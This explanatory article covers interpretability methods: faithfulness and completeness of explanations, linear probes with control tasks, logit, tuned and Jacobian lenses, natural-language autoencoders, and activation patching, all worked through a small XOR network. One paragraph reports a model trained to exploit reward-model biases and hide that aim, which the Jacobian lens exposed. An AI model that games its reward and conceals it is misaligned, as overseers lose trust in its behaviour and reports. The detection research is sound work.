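# Explaining neural networks through layer activations, weights and causal interventions: how faithful and how complete the explanations are

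## What it means to explain a network layer by layer

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Engineers choose the function's general form, and a training procedure adjusts the constants in many small steps until the function gives good outputs on example data. Such networks write text, classify images and predict how proteins fold, but nobody wrote down the methods they use. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those methods from the trained network.

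Researchers can read every parameter and intermediate value in a neural network exactly, change any of them, and run the network again. No biologist has this kind of access to a living brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a paradox that researchers have complete knowledge of a network at its lowest level but still no obvious way to turn that knowledge into an understanding of what the network does. Methods for doing so differ a great deal, but any explanation they produce may fail to match the network's own computation or may cover only part of it.

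### Layers, activations and weights

Most networks compute in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next layer. In lecture notes on such networks, Kang writes a two-layer network as f(x) = f2(f1(x)). A deeper network adds more functions to this chain. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input, and its weights are the constants that determine how it transforms what it receives. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations change with the input. Explaining a network layer by layer means stating what each function in the chain contributes to the output and what the activations between them represent.

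Each unit in a layer (often called a neuron) multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a non-linear function to the result, z. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the non-linear function, any number of layers would be equivalent to one linear function.

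Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every later layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head calculates how much weight to give each token up to that point, combines information from their streams in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at that position. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. They multiply the vector by one set of weights, apply a non-linear function, multiply by a second set of weights and add the result to the stream. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and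 these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

Apart from some rescaling steps, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything that the heads and MLP layers added to it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence against the idea that one could explain a transformer by going through these parts in turn. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and some representations seem to stretch over more than one layer. Many researchers therefore look instead for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction in activation space that does not line up with any single neuron.

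### A network small enough to write out

None of these complications arises in a well-known example from the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, whose formula and first-layer weights Cinar and Gaussier (2017), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, reproduce. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and two hidden units, h1 and h2:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

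h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2h2

All four weights in the first layer equal 1, the biases are 0 and −1, and the output weights are 1 and −2. The network has only four possible inputs, so a table can show its complete behaviour.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 exactly when the two inputs differ, a function called XOR ("exclusive or"). A linear function cannot compute it, as Kang's notes also stress. If y = a·x1 + b·x2 + c, then the outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the outputs for (0,1) and (1,0). For XOR, these sums would have to be 0 and 2. The hidden layer solves this problem by computing h2, which is zero unless both inputs are 1.

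### Why a complete record explains little

For any network and any input x, one can write down every multiplication and addition that leads to the output y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. They add that it is not usually a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The trace for the input (1,1) is 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, 2 − 2·1 = 0. It shows that the output is 0 but not that the network compares its inputs. For a language model with billions of weights, the trace contains billions of multiplications and covers only one prompt, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens.

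Philosophers of science faced this problem long before neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that, on most accounts, claims can be true, accurate and well supported without explaining anything, such as the entry for a bird in a field guide. On Carl Hempel's influential model, an explanation is a sound deductive argument with a law of nature among its premises. Wesley Salmon objected with the case of John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them gets pregnant, so Jones doesn't get pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills are not why he doesn't get pregnant. Irrelevancies, Salmon wrote, are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". A full trace of a network likewise includes every operation, whether or not it affected the result.

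Three levels of analysis, which the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982 and Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to networks, help to explain what the trace lacks. The computational level concerns the goal of a computation, which here is to report whether two inputs differ. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that reach the goal. Here, h1 holds the number of ones in the input, h2 holds the amount by which that number exceeds one, and the output layer subtracts twice h2 from h1. The implementation level concerns the weights, the multiplications and the hardware that carries them out. Researchers know essentially everything about a network at this level. The algorithmic description of the XOR network is shorter than its table and would still be correct if someone stored the same numbers in another format. Researchers would like to have this kind of description for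 a language model.

To provide understanding, an explanation must be in terms that a person can use, as well as short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression because a good explanation exploits regularities and lets a person reproduce or predict many observations from a few statements. But compression alone is not enough, since zipping a document does not help anyone understand it.

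### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation in human terms may appeal to people for reasons unrelated to the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Earlier work had often conflated the two. The paper's worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful account of why the model made it. Human methods are also an unreliable guide to what a network does. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock). Instead of carrying, as people might, it used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised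 only in retrospect.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor does better performance by users show that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights reflect nothing about how the model decides. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* includes a related requirement that a check must be able to refute the explanation, which the 2026 paper calls independence. Some earlier methods failed such a check badly, producing the same explanations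 after researchers had replaced the model's weights with random ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg also propose measuring faithfulness in degrees instead of treating it as all or nothing, either for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. An explanation approximates the model, so it loses information by definition, and it is always possible to find an input on which the explanation and the model disagree.

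Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match the network's own. For example, one could explain the XOR network as computing s1 = x1(1 − x2) and s2 = x2(1 − x1), then adding them. This explanation has perfect behavioural faithfulness because its outputs are right for all four inputs. But its intermediate states for the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) are (0,1) and (1,0), whereas the network has the same hidden activations, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, for both. Relabelling s1 and s2 cannot fix this mismatch, because the network's first layer discards which input was 1. The network and this explanation are also a counterexample to an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and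 only if they reason in the same way.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi formally define explanatory faithfulness for a model M, a distribution of input data D and an explanation E in the form of an algorithm. E is explanatorily faithful to M over D to the extent that the intermediate activations s_i that E gives at each layer i closely match M's activations x_i for inputs from D. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the data distribution.

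The definition assumes that the network contains something worth matching. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption as the "Explanatory View". They hold that a trained network that generalises to new data contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of computations over learned representations, and that the researcher's task is to extract it. They count a pattern of activations as a representation only if it carries information about some property, the network uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Their argument borrows from the philosophy of science, where realists hold that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Similarly, they argue, the success of networks on new data would be a miracle if their internal structure did not correspond to structure in the world.

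This is a better argument for the existence of some internal structure than for any particular account of it. The two ways of computing XOR are equally successful, so we can't tell from a network's success which one it uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a researcher has no prior guarantee of having found the right account, and they apply the argument again to the explanation itself. They argue that if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass causal tests of whether they are representations, it would be a strange coincidence for the explanation to be wrong. They also concede that some networks only memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, and that the explanations of such networks may not be interesting.

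*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, 2026) adopts the definition but identifies two problems with it. The first concerns the phrase "at each layer". Engineers can often flatten a computation that spans several layers into fewer, or spread it over more, so the boundaries between layers need not match the steps of the algorithm. The second, more fundamental problem is that agreement on naturally occurring data is only observational, so an explanation can agree with every activation and still be wrong about what causes what.

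In the XOR network, an explanation can match every intermediate state and output on every possible input and still get the mechanism wrong. Suppose someone describes h1 and h2 correctly but claims that the output depends on h1 alone, through the formula y = h1(2 − h1). For h1 = 0, 1 and 2, the formula gives the correct outputs, 0, 1 and 0. But it gives h2 no effect on the output, while the network uses both h1 and h2. The error shows up only when one intervenes on the network. If h2 is forced to 0 on input (1,1), the network's output changes from 0 to 2, while the formula still gives 0.

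More ordinary data would not help, since the table already contains all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the same limit for statistics in general. If B causes both A and C, the correlations can be the same as if A causes B and B causes C. Gauderis and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the match on interventional data, which comes from runs in which the researcher has changed something inside the network. This is also closer to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi intended, since elsewhere in their paper they require the explanation to match the model's causal structure at each stage. Activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run, is the basic tool for such tests, and the theory of causal abstraction defines the conditions a whole algorithm must meet to pass them.

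### Four ways of being partial

Even a faithful explanation usually doesn't cover the whole network. It may apply to only some inputs, include only some components, account for only part of the output, or lack precision.

In the simplest case, an explanation holds for only some inputs. "y = h1" is exact on three of the four inputs to the XOR network and fails on (1,1), where h1 is 2 and the output is 0. Restricting it to "unless both inputs are 1, the output equals h1" removes the exception. Jacovi and Goldberg had this sort of local faithfulness in mind when they proposed grading explanations by region of the input space.

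An explanation can also leave out components. A researcher might establish that h2 is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and that the output layer subtracts twice h2, without explaining h1. Gauderis and colleagues treat this as normal in the field, and their formal framework allows some components to remain unexplained. Researchers who study circuits, the subsets of components they consider responsible for one behaviour, leave out the other components by design.

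When the output is a sum, an explanation may account for only some of the terms. For the input (1,1), the XOR network adds 2 from h1 and −2 from h2, so a researcher who understands only h1's contribution has explained a part of the output that h2 cancels. A transformer's residual stream adds up the contributions of many heads and MLP layers, and explanations of transformers often account for only part of the score that the model gives to a token.

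Precision is the least obvious of the four. An explanation can be correct about when each unit is active without capturing the unit's value. For example, one could describe h1 as the answer to "is at least one input 1?" and h2 as the answer to "are both inputs 1?", and many people would find this the most natural account of the network. But this description treats h1 as a yes or no, and h1 is 2 on the input (1,1). If we replace that 2 with 1 and keep the network's output weights, the result is 1 − 2 = −1, where the network gives 0. Whether this loss of precision matters depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that one must also choose the metric. Gauderis and colleagues include the same choice in their framework as a tolerance that the user sets.

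An explanation's score can depend heavily on the metric. Taken as a claim about all four inputs, "y = h1" is correct for 75 per cent of them. Another common measure is variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the explanation's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. The formula's only mistake is an error of 2, so its squared error is 4. Always guessing the average, 0.5, gives an error of 0.5 on each input and a total squared error of 1. The variance explained is therefore 1 − 4/1 = −3, so by this measure the formula is much worse than always guessing 0.5, even though that guess is never right.

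### Incomplete without being false

Even if nearly all explanations are partial, they need not be false. Philosophers have drawn this distinction for explanations in ordinary science. *Probability, explanation, and information* (Railton, 1981) introduced the idea of an ideal explanatory text, which would contain everything relevant to why an event occurred. Nobody ever writes out such a text. Actual explanations give information about it, and they are explanatory to the extent that they reduce our uncertainty about what it contains. On this view, the bare statement that h2 lowers the output of the XOR network already explains something, because it rules out the formula h1(2 − h1).

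The ideal text also means that an explanation's relevance does not depend only on what the audience wants. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) reports that Salmon turned to Railton's idea because he thought that accounts based only on the questioner's interests had no room for objective relations of relevance. Similarly, a researcher chooses which inputs, components and level of precision to study in a network based on their purposes, but those purposes do not change whether h2 affects y.

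Carl Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) is more critical of incomplete accounts. Using the Hodgkin and Huxley model of the nerve impulse as an example, Craver separates models that explain from models that are useful in other ways. Some of the latter only summarise data, as the columns for x1, x2 and y do in the XOR table. Others are sketches, which have gaps or filler terms in place of crucial details. "h1 counts the ones, and something corrects the count when there are two" is a sketch that is true of this network but has a large gap. A third kind describes how a mechanism could work, whether or not it does work that way. The account that adds x1(1 − x2) and x2(1 − x1) has no gaps, but it is false as a description of this network.

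An incomplete explanation can mislead if it doesn't say that something is missing. Someone who learns only that h1 contributes 2 to the output on the input (1,1) has learned a fact about the network but will wrongly expect the output to be 2.

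## Reading the activations of each layer

The most direct way to use access to a network is to run it on an input, record the activations at one layer as a vector of numbers, and translate that vector into terms a person understands. The translation may be a single label, a list of words or a whole paragraph. Methods differ mainly in where the translation comes from. If researchers have to train the translator, they need some way to tell whether its answers come from the network or from the translator.

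### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their method to placing thermometers at many points in a network. To build a probe for layer k, a researcher runs a trained network on many labelled examples, records the activations h_k for each one, and trains a separate classifier to predict the label from them:

f_k(h_k) = softmax(W h_k + b)

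W holds one row of weights for each possible label, b holds one constant for each label, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b, so it doesn't change the network. The labels can be the classes that the network predicts or any other property, such as a word's part of speech. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy at each layer on examples not used in training.

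Alain and Bengio applied probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 blocks of layers. A probe on the raw pixels chose the wrong class for 99 per cent of images. The error rate was 94 per cent after the first block, 76 per cent after the seventh, 51 per cent after the thirteenth and 31 per cent after the last.

Such a curve shows that information about the image becomes easier for a linear classifier to use in later layers. The amount of information cannot increase, because each layer receives only what the previous layers pass on. In the XOR network, for example, no linear classifier can compute XOR from x1 and x2, but one can compute it from the hidden units by checking whether h1 − 2h2 is above 0.5. Yet the hidden layer contains less information than the input, because its activations are the same for (0,1) and (1,0).

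Probes can score well on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio put probes on a network for recognising handwritten digits while its weights were still random, and the probes' error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across its layers. So a probe's accuracy means little without something to compare it with.

### When the probe does the work

More powerful probes, with hidden layers of their own, make this problem worse. Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech from a language model's activations. The activation at a word usually reveals which word it is, so a powerful probe can identify the word and return the tag it memorised for that word in training. It would score well even if the language model had no representation of nouns and verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently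 expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

Their remedy is a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, and the word kept this tag wherever it occurred. Random tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. These are some of their results, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates the spread of transformers:

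| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0) than with real ones (92.3).

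Control tasks can also change which layer appears to represent a property best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer predicted parts of speech more accurately than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but they were less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. Differences in accuracy between layers can therefore partly reflect how easily the probe identifies words.

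*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objected to this measure. The paper used a different kind of probe, which scored 74.48 per cent on a random-tag task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This would make the probe the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels. This seems logically right to me, because a word's random tag depends only on which word it is, and the activations do encode that.

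A low selectivity score is a reason to distrust the probe, but it does not show that the property is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, interprets low selectivity the same way.

Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcuts a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect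 prediction scores 1.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe answers only the question that its labels pose. The logit lens needs no labels and no training. A transformer turns its final residual stream into token scores, and the lens applies this last step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). For the residual stream h_l at layer l, the formula is:

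LogitLens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Here, norm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which produces the token scores. The output is a probability for each token. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) note in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this calculation is the same as setting the contributions of all later layers to zero.

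In nostalgebraist's main example, the 48-layer version of GPT-2 is given part of a paper's abstract. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens ranks "oreceptor" first at earlier layers, which would make "autoreceptor", and "oregressive" first at later layers, which correctly makes "autoregressive". After "175", the top token changes from "million" to a comma across the layers, but the next word in the abstract is "billion". The lens therefore shows what the model predicts, even when the prediction is wrong.

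Another example shows how much the lens can miss. GPT-2 is given a sentence about one meaning of the word "plasma", followed by "Other times, when people say", and has to predict "plasma" next. The word reaches the top of the readout only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some representation of the word in order to copy it, but for most of the network that representation did not look like a prediction. According to the post, the lens shows only some of what is going on.

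The lens works because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use throughout the model but doesn't guarantee it. As nostalgebraist observes, a model could rotate the vector at every layer and still perform the same computation, and the lens would then return nonsense. An unreadable result is therefore weak evidence that a layer contains nothing of interest.

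The lens fails on several models. In one example from Belrose and colleagues, it gives no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers is often just the input token. The lens also systematically favours some tokens. Averaged over many texts, its predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B differ from the model's final predictions by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

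Belrose and colleagues trace these failures to two causes. Later layers may add something other than zero on average, and the coordinates of the residual stream drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for both:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The constant vector b_l represents the average contribution of the later layers, and the matrix A_l converts the coordinates of layer l into those of the final layer. Both are trained so that the lens matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. Since the target is the model's output and not the correct answer, training does not push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had much less bias.

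Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens relies on the same directions in activation space as the model. They found the directions with the most influence on the lens's output, removed each one from the model's residual stream, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large influence on the lens but a small one on the model.

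This is good evidence that the lens reads something real, but the training target creates a different problem. Suppose a model answers a question in two steps, and a middle layer represents only the result of the first. Training still rewards the lens for producing the final answer from anything at that layer that correlates with that answer. A 2026 comparison of the two lenses found that the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the output on such questions. The tuned lens is therefore a good measure of how predictable the output is from each layer, but a poor guide to the intermediate steps.

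### The Jacobian lens

That comparison comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in July 2026. They replace the trained correction with one that they calculate from the model. For any prompt, one can work out how much each number in the final residual stream would change if one slightly changed each number in the residual stream at layer l. The table of these rates of change is a matrix called the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts, over the position t of the change and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

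J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

JLens_l(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l left every vector unchanged, this method would be the logit lens. An activation's effect in a single prompt depends on how the model uses it there, so the matrix is averaged over many contexts to capture which words the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words for each layer and position.

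Intermediate steps appear in these lists. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears at middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers rise in the rankings after roughly the first third of the network, and their rankings diverge about 71 per cent of the way through. The number 21 reaches the top first, followed by 42 about 8 per cent of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers.

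To find out whether the model relies on these representations, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one for another. The lens scores each word in the vocabulary using that word's own direction in activation space. When they swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the residual stream and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent on Haiku 4.5.

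Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6". This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" direction contained a trace of "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth.

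They also tried the lens on a model with a known hidden aim. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in the reward models used for training, and to hide this aim. At the start of the model's responses, the lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias", even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim, or when they used the logit lens on the model that had it.

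Typically, about 25 of the lens's word directions are active at once in the middle layers, and they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. But variance is a poor measure of their importance. Gurnee and colleagues split the representations of individual concepts into a part made up of lens directions, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it. Swapping the lens part for that of another item brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent.

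The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once, including speech. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens directions play a similar role in language models. When they removed the ten strongest directions at each position across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, but scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed. The readout therefore covers some kinds of processing much better than others.

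According to the paper, the lens can show only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related, and some lists make no sense to the researchers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readout is mostly noise, and the researchers do not know whether those layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to find them. The main experiments use Claude models, whose weights are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments exactly. However, readouts for some open models are available.

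### Models that describe activations in words

Sentences can express relations that a list of words cannot, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations in prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts that use supervised training. In these, a language model receives an activation and a question about it. It learns from examples whose answers researchers know from the text that produced the activation. Karvonen and colleagues, who named such models activation oracles in 2025, found that they answer better after learning to reconstruct the source text. Researchers can check the answers when they know the truth, but they usually don't know it for the most interesting questions, which are about what a model has inferred but not said.

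A natural language autoencoder avoids the need for known answers. It consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a token and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to produce h again. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction:

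loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Without initial training, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source texts. The reconstructions then explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, rising to 60 to 80 per cent after the main training.

These figures do not measure whether the descriptions are true. The loss does not require sentences to carry their ordinary meaning, and since the two models are trained together, the reconstructor can learn to extract useful information from a false statement. The descriptions often contain false claims about the input. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might mention a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually fit the theme of the text, and that claims repeated at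 several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

They therefore looked for evidence outside the autoencoder. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of this line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When this change was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. The description evidently captured something that affects the rhyme, but not a complete plan.

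In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne", so "vodka" probably did not prompt this description. The descriptions also led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in other languages. This finding supports the descriptions more strongly than any reconstruction score does, because the training data could have turned out to be normal.

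Hewitt and Liang's worry applies especially to verbalisers, because a verbaliser is in effect a probe as large as the model it describes, with all of that model's knowledge. If an activation encodes a few clues about a user, the verbaliser may infer something from them that the original model never inferred. Even a true description can therefore overstate what the original model inferred.

### Present but not used

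Even a perfectly accurate reading of a layer doesn't show whether the network uses the information found there. Suppose we add a third hidden unit to the XOR network, h3 = max(0, x1), and give it an output weight of 0. A probe on the hidden layer can now read x1 without error, but h3 has no effect on the output. To discover this without reading the weights, we have to intervene on the network, for example by ablation or activation patching.

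In a large model, most of what a probe picks up may have little influence on the task. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the unspoken step in 90 two-step questions, such as "China" when the prompt only hints at the country. Each probe was the average activation over prompts that implied the concept, minus the average over all the concepts. They split each probe into a part made up of lens directions, which held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant lens directions at their original values, the figure fell to 6 per cent.

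The same readable information can also matter for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 different tasks on Spanish passages, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all of them. They then swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. Writing Spanish requires information about the language, so the model must get this information from a representation that the lens doesn't read.

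A model can also use information that the lens does not show. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks its own lines at about the right column, so it must keep track of their length. Yet no numbers appear in the readout, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties does not move the line breaks. When the model is asked how many characters a line has, numbers appear in the readout at twenty positions in the prompt, and the same swap changes the answer from 46 to 65. The model uses the length of the line in both tasks, but it represents that length in a form the lens can read only when it is asked for the count.

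## Changing activations to find what the network uses

To claim that an activation represents something, researchers need evidence that the network uses the information the activation carries. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property on some input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a representation has the same three parts.

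The unit h2 in the XOR network meets all three criteria. It carries information about whether both inputs are 1. The network uses this information, since forcing h2 to 0 changes the output for (1,1). If a fault set h2 to 1 on the input (0,1), the output layer would subtract 2, as it does when both inputs are 1, and give −1 instead of 1.

Harding includes misrepresentation among her criteria because researchers often want to explain a network's mistakes. In one of her examples, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if the activations can represent a verb when the word is a noun. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves,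 so a test for representation need not include the possibility of error. It also objects that Harding ties every representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representations less general. Neither objection affects the distinction between carrying information and using it, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also draws.

To test for use, Harding proposes changing an activation vector so that it carries less information about the property but otherwise stays the same. If the output gets worse, the network was using the information. The first condition is hard to meet because nobody knows how the later layers use the vector. Harding therefore requires the change to make every plausible probe's predictions of the property less certain, where a plausible probe is, for example, linear and no larger than necessary. The second condition is hard to meet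 because the same vector also carries information about other properties. When BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", it correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A change that removes information about which nouns are plural may also damage information about the sentence's structure, and a worse answer would then not show which of the two the model used.

### Activation patching

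Activation patching avoids some of these difficulties by taking the new value from another run of the same network. If the two inputs are alike except for one property, most of what the activation carries stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. The method needs three runs:

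1. In the clean run, the network processes the prompt whose answer the researcher wants to explain ("The Colosseum is in"), and the researcher saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the network processes the other prompt ("The Louvre is in"), and the researcher saves those activations too.
3. In the patched run, the network processes one of the prompts again, but the researcher overwrites a chosen activation with its saved value from the other prompt. All later layers then compute as usual.

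Researchers repeat the third run for every component they want to test. They measure the result with some score M for the output, such as the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". When the patch puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, the normalised effect is:

effect = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it fully restored the clean result, but other values are possible. Take the XOR network with (1,1) as the clean input, (0,1) as the corrupted input and the output y as the score. The clean run has h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 0, while the corrupted run has h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and y = 1. Restoring h1 alone gives y = 2, an effect of −1, and restoring h2 alone gives y = −1, an effect of 2. Only restoring both gives an effect of 1, because increasing h1 raises the output and increasing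 h2 lowers it.

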